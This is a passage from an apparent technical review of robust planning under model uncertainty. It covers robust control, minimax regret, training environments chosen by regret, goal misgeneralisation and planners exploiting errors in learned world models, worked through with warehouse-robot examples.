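min over u of max over w of [ (x + u + w)² + u² − θw² ]

Take the adversary's choice first. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = (x + u)/(θ − 1). Substituting this back leaves

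θ/(θ − 1) × (x + u)² + u²

The adversary multiplies the penalty for being off the line by θ/(θ − 1) but leaves the penalty for steering unchanged, so the best response is u = −θx/(2θ − 1).

| Price θ | Steering u | Worst shove w | Cost if no shove comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | −0.50x | 0 | 0.50x² |
| 4 | −0.57x | 0.14x | 0.51x² |
| 2 | −0.67x | 0.33x | 0.56x² |
| 1.25 | −0.83x | 0.67x | 0.72x² |

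At θ = 2 the robot steers by 2x/3 instead of x/2, which raises its cost by 11 percent if no shove comes and lowers it by 6 percent if the shove is x/3. At θ = 1, only steering all the way back to the line keeps the worst case finite. Below 1, each extra unit of w² adds more to the robot's cost than to the adversary's penalty, so the adversary can push the cost up without limit whatever the robot does. The designer therefore can't ask for more protection by lowering θ below 1.

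The robust response matches the ordinary response to a pessimistic forecast. If the robot were certain of a shove of x/3, it would steer by half of x + x/3, which is 2x/3. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that this holds generally for linear systems with quadratic costs. The planner can optimise as if it knew the future and then replace the unknown future values with forecasts. Guarding against model error changes only those forecasts.

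Penalizing the adversary's shove and limiting its size can lead to different behaviour. If the adversary could shove without penalty up to a limit of ε, the robot would steer by x when x is smaller than ε and by (x + ε)/2 when it is larger. Near the line it would cancel its whole error, and far from the line it would behave almost as if there were no adversary, so its steering could not be a fixed multiple of x. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control* reaches a similar conclusion for longer problems, where the optimal defence is nonlinear even when the system is linear.

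### Why uncertainty can also call for a weaker response

So far, uncertainty about the model has made the robot steer harder. In 1967, however, the economist William Brainard concluded that a government should use its economic policies less when it is unsure how strongly they work.

In the robot's version of his problem, the strength of the steering motor is unknown. Steering by u moves the robot by bu, where b is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The expected cost is (x + u)² + 0.25u² + u², which is lowest at u = −0.44x, compared with −0.50x if b were known to be 1. The best response is smaller under uncertainty because the more the robot steers, the less certain it is of where it will end up.

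The difference comes from where the error enters, not from Brainard's use of averages instead of worst cases. An adversary who adds a shove makes it more urgent to get back to the line, whereas an error that multiplies the action makes the action less reliable. If b could be anything between 0.5 and 1.5 and the robot prepared for the worst, it would still steer by only 0.40x, because the worst case is a weak motor, which corrects less for the same effort. And if the shoves were random and averaged zero, the robot would steer by x/2, just as it would without them.

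The error in Doyle's counterexample is of Brainard's kind, and the controller tolerates less of it as the designer puts more weight on correcting the state. Onatski and Stock's *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model of the US Economy* applied robust control to a two-equation model and found that the robust policies were more aggressive than the ordinary one in most cases, but not all. A designer who asks for "robustness" without saying what might be wrong may or may not get a more aggressive policy.

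### Paying for relative entropy

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted the game to models made of probabilities. Let p be the reference model's distribution over outcomes s, and let V(s) be the value of each outcome. The adversary picks another distribution q to solve

min over q of [ Σ q(s)V(s) + θ Σ q(s) log( q(s)/p(s) ) ]

The second sum is the relative entropy of q from p, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The QuantEcon lecture *Doubts or Variability?* calls the resulting preferences multiplier preferences. This penalty is close to the penalty on squared disturbances, because shifting a normal distribution with a variance of 1 by w produces a relative entropy of w²/2.

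To find the worst distribution, set the derivative with respect to each q(s) to zero, using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

V(s) + θ log( q(s)/p(s) ) + θ + λ = 0

Solving for q gives

q(s) = p(s) exp(−V(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(s) exp(−V(s)/θ)

This is called exponential tilting. The adversary makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely, by a factor that depends exponentially on the outcome's value. Substituting q into the objective gives a penalised value of −θ log Z.

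In the example of the loaded cart at the foot of the ramp, outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At θ = 16, tilting changes these probabilities to about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The penalised value is then 6.0, the same as the guaranteed value of the detour, so the robot takes the ramp when θ is above 16 and the detour when it is below.

The penalty also gives a guarantee that weakens gradually. Since −θ log Z is a minimum over all distributions, the expected value under any q is at least −θ log Z minus θ times the relative entropy of q. With a fixed uncertainty set, the maximin guarantee no longer holds if the true model is even slightly outside the set, whereas here a slightly larger error lowers the bound only slightly. However, relative entropy is infinite if q includes an outcome to which p gives no probability. If the reference model gives carts no probability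 of skidding in the aisles, the adversary can't choose a model in which they might skid, however small θ is.

The formula −θ log Z is also exactly how a person with a certain kind of risk aversion would value the gamble while trusting p completely. For large θ, it is roughly the expected value minus 1/(2θ) times the variance. Control that uses this formula is called risk-sensitive control. It makes the same choices as a planner who is neutral towards risk but distrusts the model, so nobody can tell the two apart from their choices.

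This matters in economics because the prices of shares and bonds seem to imply an enormous dislike of risk. According to a QuantEcon lecture, Thomas Tallarini could match American data only with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 or 75, depending on how he modelled consumption. Robert Lucas objected that no one had found such values in people's portfolios, insurance choices or wages. Barillas and colleagues replied in 2009 that much of this apparent risk aversion could be doubt about the model. In the lecture's simpler model, consumption grows by about 2 percent a year, and a coefficient of 50 is equivalent to planning for growth of about 1.5 percent, which seems much less extreme.

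### Setting the price from the data

A planner still needs a value for θ. Hansen and Sargent propose guarding only against models that the available data could not easily have ruled out. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use statistical detection theory to work out how much model error a decision-maker should guard against, given the historical record.

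The planner starts with a trial value of θ and the worst-case model it produces. A hypothetical statistician receives a data set as long as the real one, generated with equal probability by the reference model or the worst-case model, and picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong model. It is 50 percent if the models are identical and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart. The planner adjusts θ until this probability reaches a chosen target.

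The lecture's figures for consumption growth are 235 quarters of data and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 50, the worst-case model lowers average quarterly growth by 0.245 standard deviations. The detection-error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −0.245 × √235 / 2, which is about 3 percent, so the data could fairly reliably distinguish the worst-case model from the reference model. Targeting a detection-error probability of 10 percent would lower the coefficient to about 34.

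Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, describe these probabilities as a way to discipline the amount of robustness. The probabilities make an obscure parameter easier to discuss, but choosing the target probability is still a matter of judgement. The next table applies the method to the ramp and its 240 logged attempts, using a normal approximation.

| Target detection error | Price θ | Tilted chance of losing the crates | Penalised value of ramp | Choice |
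|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 0.26 | 6.17 | Ramp |
| 5% | 19 | 0.28 | 6.08 | Ramp |
| 1% | 13.5 | 0.31 | 5.91 | Detour |

The data can't determine whether 5 percent or 1 percent is the right target, and the robot's choice depends on the target. The target should probably depend on how bad it would be to drop the crates, but that affects the detection calculation only through the shape of the worst-case model.

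A deeper problem is that the method measures only what the old data could have revealed. A statistician with the logs from before the resurfacing would easily reject a model in which carts skid in the aisles, so a planner using the method would not guard against skidding. Detectability is a sound basis for choosing which errors to guard against only if the robot will work in the same conditions that produced the data.

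### Training against an adversary

Solving these games exactly requires simple dynamics or a small number of states. For larger problems, researchers train the adversary alongside the policy. A well-known version, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (Pinto et al., 2017), trains one neural network to control a simulated robot and a second to disturb it, alternating between the two. The resulting policies performed better under changes such as a heavier body or a more slippery floor. The method needs a simulator that the adversary can interfere with during training.

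A learned world model removes that requirement, because the adversary can distort the model's predictions instead. For offline problems, Rigter trained the world model as the adversary. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) leaves the world model unchanged and adds a second network, which takes the world model's prediction, a normal distribution, and outputs an altered one. The second network is trained to minimize the relative entropy between the two distributions plus η times the value of the predicted outcome. Dividing this objective by η gives Hansen and Sargent's penalty, with θ = 1/η.

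They tested the method on simulated robots by changing a pendulum's mass, or the torso mass and floor friction for two walking or hopping robots. It beat the same algorithm without an adversary in most tests, though each method had only three training runs. Its results often fell between those of ordinary training and those of Pinto's method. On the hopping robot, the adversary made the torso rotate faster and the leg joints move more slowly, both of which make a fall more likely. Larger values of η produced larger distortions. The designer still sets η by hand, so the neural version, like the economists' version, doesn't settle how much model error to guard against.

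In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) postpone the choice until after training. Their method takes a finished policy and world model and replans at every step. During each rollout, an adversary shifts every predicted state in the direction that lowers its estimated value most, up to a fixed distance. The planner looks for actions that do well despite these shifts. This limit is again a hard boundary, but the user can change its size without retraining.

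Over five training runs, the method reduced the loss of performance when experimenters changed the robots' physical properties. On the hopping robot, limits between 0.045 and 0.075 worked about equally well, and performance fell at 0.12. The experimenters found this by testing in perturbed simulators, which the warehouse owner does not have. The method also has no formal guarantee for rollouts longer than one step. The adversary lowers the policy's estimated value under normal conditions, because nobody has trained an estimate of its value under attack.

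On a simulated robot arm, the method worked only with an added safeguard that cut rollouts short when the predictions of an ensemble of world models differed too much. Without it, the robust planner did worse than the original policy. The adversary's shifts and the planner's new actions both led rollouts into states where the learned model was unreliable, and Herremans and colleagues attribute the failure to the planner exploiting the model's errors there.

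## How does minimax regret choose a policy, and what can mislead it?

Maximin and robust control judge a policy by how badly it could do. Minimax regret judges it by how far it could fall short of the best policy for the true model. For a finite set of complete models P₁, P₂ and so on, the rule solves

min over π of max over i of [ V*(Pᵢ) − V(π, Pᵢ) ]

where V*(Pᵢ) is the value of the best policy under Pᵢ. Computing the V* terms takes one ordinary planning problem per model. The difficulty is finding a single policy that stays close to all of these optima, because the robot doesn't know which model applies.

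Suppose the warehouse robot is at a junction. It can take the aisles, worth 8 if they are clear and 3 if they are crowded. Or it can drive to the loading area and choose between a ramp, worth 9 if dry and 0 if icy, and a lift, which is always worth 5. Crowding and ice are unrelated, so there are four models.

| Plan | Worst model for regret | Best value there | Value of plan there | Largest regret |
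|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles | Aisles crowded, ramp dry | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Loading area, then ramp | Aisles clear, ramp icy | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Loading area, then lift | Ramp dry | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The lift has the lowest maximum regret of the three plans, so minimax regret picks it. A table is enough here, but longer problems need a recursion.

### Adding up regret one step at a time

Rigter and colleagues found a way to split a policy's regret into contributions from individual actions. They work with costs on trips that end at a goal, but the idea is the same for discounted rewards. Fix one model P, and let V*(s) be the best value obtainable from state s under P. The gap of an action is the value lost by taking that action and then acting optimally:

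gap(s, a) = V*(s) − [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The regret of a policy π from state s is the gap of the action it takes plus the discounted average regret from the next state:

R(s, π) = gap(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) R(s′, π)

This is the regret Bellman equation. It works because each optimal value in the middle of the trip appears twice with opposite signs, once as the value still to come and once as the benchmark for the next step, so the two cancel. If the ramp is dry, driving to the loading area has a gap of 0, since it leads to the best option, and taking the lift has a gap of 9 − 5 = 4. The gaps add up to 4, which matches the table.

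An older approximation by Ahmed and colleagues compares only the immediate rewards of the actions available at each state. At the junction, driving to the loading area would count as a large loss because the drive itself earns nothing, even if the ramp at the end is worth 9.

To handle several models, Rigter and colleagues let an adversary choose a model at every step to maximize the total of the gaps. They solved this game with value iteration and claimed that the solution was exact when the uncertainties are independent (state-action rectangular). Rigter withdrew the claim in his thesis and described the method as an approximation.

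The junction shows how the method can fail. Crowding affects only the aisles and ice affects only the ramp, so the uncertainties are independent. At the loading area, the lift's largest gap is 4 (if the ramp is dry) and the ramp's is 5 (if it is icy), so the recursion selects the lift. At the junction, the largest gap for driving to the loading area is 8 − 5 = 3, if the aisles are clear and the ramp is icy. The recursion adds this 3 to the lift's 4, even though one requires an icy ramp and the other a dry one. It therefore assigns the plan a regret of 7 and chooses the aisles, whose largest regret is 6. The correct choice was the lift, whose largest regret is 4.

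The total of 7 requires the ramp to be icy when the robot sets out and dry when it arrives. Under rectangularity, this kind of contradiction can't occur in the ordinary robust Bellman equation, because each step uses only the model's predictions for the current state and action. But a gap also depends on V*, and therefore on the model's predictions for every later state, so the adversary can use one prediction about the ramp to calculate the gap at the junction and a different one at the loading area. The recursion still gives an upper bound on a policy's largest regret, since the adversary could always use the same model at every step.

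### Holding the adversary to one model for longer

Rigter and colleagues reduce the problem by planning in blocks of n steps. For each block, the robot commits to a short policy, called an option, and the adversary has to use a single model. With n = 2, one block covers the whole trip from the junction, so the ramp can't change from icy to dry on the way and the method correctly picks the lift. Two-step blocks would also rule out the cart that is heavy at the back when it climbs the ramp and at the front when it descends.

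Longer blocks take much more computation. The planner solves a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) for every state in every round. The size of that program can grow exponentially with n, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with its size. But multiplying n by a whole number never raises the lowest bound on regret the planner can reach. For example, going from two steps to four can't make the bound worse, although the proof doesn't cover going from two to three.

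Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three problems with linked uncertainties. In the first, a doctor chooses among three treatments each day, and each model describes how a different kind of patient responds. In the second, a rescuer crosses a grid with swamps and obstacles whose exact locations are unknown. In the third, an underwater glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day, and the 12 models are hourly forecasts of the currents.

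They scored each policy by dividing its largest regret by that of the worst policy any method produced for the same problem. Their method generally had lower regret than maximin planning and the older approximation, and it improved as n increased. An exact search over deterministic policies that depend only on the current state was also competitive, but it exceeded the 600-second time limit on the medical problem.

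The medical tests used 250 random problems. Average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.91 on the 15 models that the planners worked with. On 100 new models, the best average was 0.57, achieved by a different method from the one that did best on the original 15. Low regret on a sample of models is therefore only a rough guide to regret on other models.

### Exact search and spare policies

Lutz and colleagues used a 3-SAT construction to show that minimax regret is NP-hard even for a single policy. They also developed KAPS, an exact search algorithm that avoids checking most policies.

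KAPS starts with every action allowed in every state. It then picks a state and an action and splits the policies into those that take the action there and those that don't. For each group, it solves every model separately under the group's restrictions and compares the result with that model's unrestricted optimum. The largest shortfall is a lower bound on the regret of every policy in the group, because solving the models separately lets the robot use a different policy for each one, which can never increase the shortfall. If the bound is no lower than the regret of the best policy found so far, KAPS discards the whole group.

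The table shows the largest regret of the policy each method found within five minutes on four of the 13 test problems. "Average model" means planning for the average of all the models. "Best borrowed policy" means finding the optimal policy for each model and keeping the one whose largest regret is lowest.

| Problem | Average model | Best borrowed policy | Rigter and colleagues (3 steps) | Earlier exact method | KAPS |
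|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Disaster rescue, small | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Disaster rescue, large | 3.33 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Taxi | 35.4 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

KAPS had the lowest regret on 11 of the 13 problems and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine, compared with three for the earlier exact method. On the taxi problem, the step-by-step approximation did worse than planning for the average model, so a method designed for minimax regret doesn't always reduce it.

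Lutz and colleagues were mainly interested in cases where the true model becomes known just before the work begins. A rescue team, for example, may survey a disaster area on arrival. It could then use the best plan for that layout, but it can't train for every possible layout in advance. KAPS divides the models into k groups and finds one policy for each group. The team then uses the policy for the group that contains the true model, and KAPS chooses the groups and policies to minimise the largest regret that could result.

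Adding a second policy always reduced regret more than adding any further policy. It eliminated regret on a power-management problem and on a small grid with holes in unknown places, and reduced it substantially on the other problems. This is useful when each policy needs separate approval, but the benefit depends on identifying the model in time. A survey can reveal which roads are blocked, but a robot with an ensemble of learned models usually has no equivalent way to find out which model is right, and possibly none of them is.

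### Regret when only the rewards are uncertain

Minimax regret is hard even if the planner knows the dynamics exactly and is unsure only of the rewards. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, attribute this result to Xu and Mannor (2009). They describe a policy by a list of numbers f, which gives the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. If r lists the corresponding rewards, the value of the policy is the sum of their products, r·f. The problem is then

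min over f of max over g and r of [ r·g − r·f ]

where g is the policy that the robot will wish it had used.

Maximin needs only the lowest value of r·f, which a linear program can find quickly when linear constraints define the possible rewards. Minimax regret is much harder to compute because the adversary chooses both r and g, and the objective multiplies these two unknowns.

Oh and Kim list every policy that is optimal for at least one possible reward function. Each policy is optimal over a region of the space of reward functions, and the algorithm finds the whole list by moving from each region to its neighbours. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas an earlier algorithm's running time grew faster, but the list can be very long. The planner then looks for the best random mixture of the listed policies, because a single policy may not be enough.

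### Tossing a coin between the aisles and the ramp

Randomising also lowers the largest regret in the original choice between two routes, where the aisles were worth 1 under both models and the ramp was worth 10 under A and −2 under B. The safe policy's largest regret was 9 and the risky policy's was 3. Suppose the robot takes the ramp with probability q. Its expected regret is then

under A: 9(1 − q)  
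under B: 3q

Raising q lowers the first regret, 9 − 9q, and raises the second, 3q, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at q = 3/4, where the largest regret is 2.25 instead of 3.

A planner that maximises expected value would be indifferent between the two routes if it gave model A a probability of 1/4, and each route would then have an expected regret of 2.25. This is the least helpful prior the planner could hold, because at any other probability one of the routes has a lower expected regret. Randomised minimax regret therefore protects against this worst case.

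Randomising helps only before the draw is made. Once the robot is committed to the aisles, its regret under A is 9 again. Some owners will also dislike a policy that takes the ramp on three days out of four for no observable reason. Maximin doesn't randomise here, because any chance of taking the ramp lowers the worst-case value below 1.

### How an unused option can change the choice

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because adding a third option can reverse its choice between two others, even if nobody would choose the third.

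Suppose the cart can also use studded tyres. They grip a slippery ramp well, so they have a value of 8 under B. Under A, where the ramp is rarely slippery, they tear up the surface and have a value of −30.

| Policy | Value under A | Value under B | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (aisles) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Risky (ramp) | 10 | −2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
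| Studded tyres | −30 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Adding the tyres as an option switches minimax regret's choice from the ramp to the aisles, even though the robot doesn't use the tyres. If the robot can randomise, it still never uses them, but adding them lowers its probability of taking the ramp from 3/4 to 1/6. Adding an unused option doesn't change the choice under maximin or expected value, because each policy's score doesn't depend on the alternatives.

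A defender of minimax regret can reply that the new option is relevant. An option affects the other regrets only if it does better than every existing option under at least one model. With the tyres, the robot could earn 8 under B, where the best had been 1, so a robot that slips on the ramp now falls much further short of what it could have earned. If the purpose is to limit that shortfall, the choice should take into account that the tyres are available.

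Maximin's choice can also depend on a payment that is the same for every policy. Suppose an insurer pays the owner 20 if B is true, whichever route the robot takes. The aisles are now worth 1 or 21 and the ramp 10 or 18, so maximin switches from the aisles to the ramp. Minimax regret still chooses the same route, because adding the same amount to every policy's value under one model leaves all the regrets unchanged.

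These replies are reasonable when the third option would actually earn what the model predicts. A designer can prevent accidental changes by fixing the list of options in advance, but a planner usually compares a policy with every other policy that the robot's actions allow. With a learned model, some of those policies may look excellent only because the model is wrong.

### Regret against an imaginary payoff

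Suppose the learned model A is wrong because the old controller never took a loaded cart over the ramp and the model generalised from empty carts. Model B is correct, so the ramp is worth −2. The safe policy's regret of 9 under A comes entirely from a payoff of 10 that doesn't exist, but minimax regret still counts it in full and selects the ramp. Maximin selects the aisles, which earn 1.

The larger the error, the more minimax regret favours the ramp. If A predicts a value of a for the ramp, with a above 1, the safe policy's regret is a − 1, and the randomised solution takes the ramp with probability (a − 1)/(a + 2).

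| Ramp's value under A | Regret of aisles under A | Minimax regret choice | Probability of ramp if randomising | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Aisles | 25% | Aisles |
| 10 | 9 | Ramp | 75% | Aisles |
| 100 | 99 | Ramp | 97% | Aisles |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | Ramp | 99.97% | Aisles |

This conclusion is an inference from the definition of regret, and no experiment described here tests it. It suggests that minimax regret is a poor match for an ensemble of learned models, although it is often a good way to avoid excessive caution when every model is credible. The benchmark V*(P) is a maximum over all policies, including any that exploit an error in P. Planners tend to find such policies because they search for high predicted values.

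Minimax regret can choose something much worse than the ramp. Suppose model A also predicts that driving straight through a shelf is worth 50, while B correctly predicts −20. The largest regret is now 49 for the aisles and 40 for the ramp. Driving into the shelf has no regret under A and a regret of 1 − (−20) = 21 under B, so minimax regret picks the shelf. A single bad model in the ensemble is enough to cause this, because the rule doesn't use probabilities and so can't give that model less weight.

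Maximin, by contrast, can be misled by a model that is wrongly pessimistic. If B is the erroneous model and the ramp is really worth 10, maximin gives up 9 on every delivery to avoid an accident that would not happen. For an offline robot this may be the better mistake, since the old controller at least used the aisles. Measuring regret against the old controller instead of each model's optimum would also remove the imaginary benchmark, but it would penalize the planner less for missing large improvements.

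### Choosing training environments by regret

Researchers also use regret to choose a policy's training environments. In regret-based unsupervised environment design, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, an adversary chooses the environments, or levels, on which the current policy has the highest regret. The policy trains on those levels, and the adversary then looks for new ones.

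An adversary that only looked for low values could fill training with mazes that have no way out. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing from it. Regret there is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose it and instead looks for levels that the current policy fails but a better policy could solve.

The method can still stall because some regret may be impossible to remove, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The robot that can't tell model A from model B has this problem, since no policy brings its largest regret below 2.25. Once a policy reaches that limit, the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall further, and the policy stops improving on the others. Beukman and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments and proposed a stricter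 objective, which selects a minimax regret policy that also acts well on the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, continued to learn after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

### Finding the rare levels that matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of training to goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one test, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse may run efficiently to the empty corner.

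Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the corner-seeking policy. That policy can fail on nearly every level after deployment.

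Minimax regret doesn't allow this. The mouse can see the whole maze, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum possible, its regret is therefore at most ε on every level, including the rare ones. The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't observe which level it is in. It also requires that the training simulator can produce the important levels and that the reward is correct in them.

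The experiments used three kinds of maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the mouse may learn to seek the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested each policy on 256 levels where the two goals conflict.

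They compared three ways of choosing training levels. Domain randomisation samples levels from the fixed training distribution. Prioritised level replay also samples from it but keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL does the same, but also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret.

Domain randomisation reliably taught the right goal only when the proportion of levels where the goals conflict (α) reached about 10 percent in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1 percent in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent. The best combination, ACCEL given the exact highest possible return for each level, was robust in all three kinds of maze at every positive α tested. At α = 0, the standard edits couldn't create a level where the goals conflict, so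 the adversary had none to find. ACCEL could succeed even then if its edits could move the cheese.

The highest possible return on a level is rarely known exactly. The practical alternative is to use the highest return that any policy has achieved on that level so far. In the chest mazes, this made ACCEL perform worse than domain randomisation. A mouse seldom gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the best return so far was far below what was possible. The estimated regret was therefore too low on the levels where the mouse had most to learn, and the adversary chose other levels.

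An imaginary payoff makes the benchmark too high, rather than too low as it was here. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learned world models as a possible place to train, and in such a model the estimate could easily be too high. If the policy once happened to reach a state where the model wrongly predicted a large reward, the best return so far would stay high for that level. The adversary would then probably keep choosing that level until the policy could collect the false reward every time.

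## Why do planners exploit the errors of learned world models?

A planner looks for the policy with the highest predicted value. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, and the search favors both kinds of policy equally. This is a problem even when the model's errors are random and average out to zero.

### Picking the highest score

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates the effect with a planner that scores three equally good policies, each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three is too high by 0.85 on average. With 10 policies, the average overestimate for the winner is 1.54. A general formula in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives about 3.2 for 1,000 policies.

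If the errors in the scores are unbiased, the winner is never underrated on average. The winner's overrating is its score minus its true value. The best policy's true value is at least as high as the winner's, and its score is no higher, so the winner's overrating is at least the best policy's score minus the best policy's true value. That difference is the error in the best policy's score, which averages zero.

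If the policies really are equally good, the planner loses nothing by this except that it expects too much. If their true values differ, the best one wins more often and the overrating falls. With three policies whose true values are 1 apart, it averages 0.54, and with values 2 apart, it averages 0.21. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A simulation error had led them to publish 0.22 and 0.05.)

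The more bad policies a planner considers, the more likely it is to choose one and suffer a serious loss. Suppose the planner knows that the aisles are worth exactly 1. It also scores untested routes, each really worth −2, with the same random errors as before. A route looks better than the aisles only if its error is above 3, and the probability of such an error is 0.13 percent. The chance that at least one route looks better is 1.3 percent with 10 routes, 13 percent with 100, and 74 percent with 1,000.

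This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they usually aren't. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each as likely to be overrated as underrated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated 75 percent of the time. If the errors always match, both options are overrated half the time and underrated the other half, so the winner's score is right on average. A world model scores every policy with the same network, so an error about a stretch of floor that every route crosses doesn't affect the comparison. The planner can exploit only errors that favour some policies over others, such as an error about the ramp.

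Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior estimate. Suppose routes in this warehouse have an average value of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A well-logged route scores 3 with a standard error of 0.5, and an unlogged one scores 6 with a standard error of 6. If everything is normally distributed, the combined estimates are 2.9 for the logged route and 1.5 for the unlogged one, so the logged route now ranks higher. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these distributions. For a learned world model, the hardest part is estimating how large the error is at each state and action, and designers use ensembles to do this.

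### Leaving the data behind

A learned model's errors tend to be largest where it has the least data. A new policy behaves differently from the controller that generated the training data, so it reaches states that the data covers thinly or not at all. Among these states, the planner steers toward those the model overrates and avoids those it underrates.

An agent that learns by trial and error eventually corrects this kind of mistake, because it tries the overrated action and sees it fail. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) notes that training in a learned model lacks this correction.

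In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured how coverage affects the predictions of a world model for a robot arm that moves small objects, stacks blocks and folds towels. The model predicts what three cameras will show after each action. They trained one version on six hours of human demonstrations, which mostly succeed, and another on six hours of robot "play", in which a vision-language model proposed tasks and the robot attempted them without supervision, often failing. They compared both versions' predictions with 533 real clips. The table gives a standard measure of the visual difference between predicted and real images, where lower is better.

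| What happened in the clip | Demonstrations, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data each, the two versions predicted successes about equally well, but the one trained on demonstrations was clearly worse at predicting failures. Its most common mistake was showing the robot succeed when the real robot had failed. A policy trained in such a model could learn that a careless grasp works.

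### Small errors over many steps

The simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002) shows that if a model's one-step predictions are nearly right at every state and action, its value estimate for every policy is nearly right too. But prediction errors build up over a rollout, so the possible error in value grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon.

Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. (This is half the L1 distance used for the ramp.) Imagine running the model and the real warehouse side by side, matching their random draws as closely as possible. At each step they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ, so after t steps they still agree with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, each step after they separate adds at most 1 to the difference, before discounting.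 Writing P̂ for the learned model and h for the effective horizon, the total is

|V(π, P̂) − V(π, P*)| ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 that no smaller bound holds in general. The table shows the bound for a model with δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon h | Highest possible value | Largest error in a policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 11 | 1.0 |
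| 50 | 50 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.7 |

At a horizon of 100 steps, a model that misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step can be wrong by half the highest possible value.

The lemma offers limited reassurance for offline learning because it requires a small error at every state and action, while training only makes the average error small on the logged ones. At state-action pairs that the old controller never tried, the error could be close to 1. The bound then allows almost any value, even if the model predicts held-out parts of the log very accurately.

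### When the model reverses a ranking

An error in a policy's value doesn't always mislead the planner. If a world model overrated every policy by exactly 100, the planner would still choose the right one. *RENEW* (2026) uses the usual informal definition of model exploitation, in which a policy finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues define exploitation by the ranking of policies instead. Two transition models P and P̂ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

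V(π, P) > V(π′, P) and V(π′, P̂) > V(π, P̂)

The ramp is an example of this. The learned model valued it at 10, but its true value was −2, while the aisles were worth 1 both in the model and in reality.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable. Their theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which means that it includes some policy and all the policies that slight changes to its action probabilities could produce. Every pair of models is then exploitable, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value or the two models rank all policies identically.

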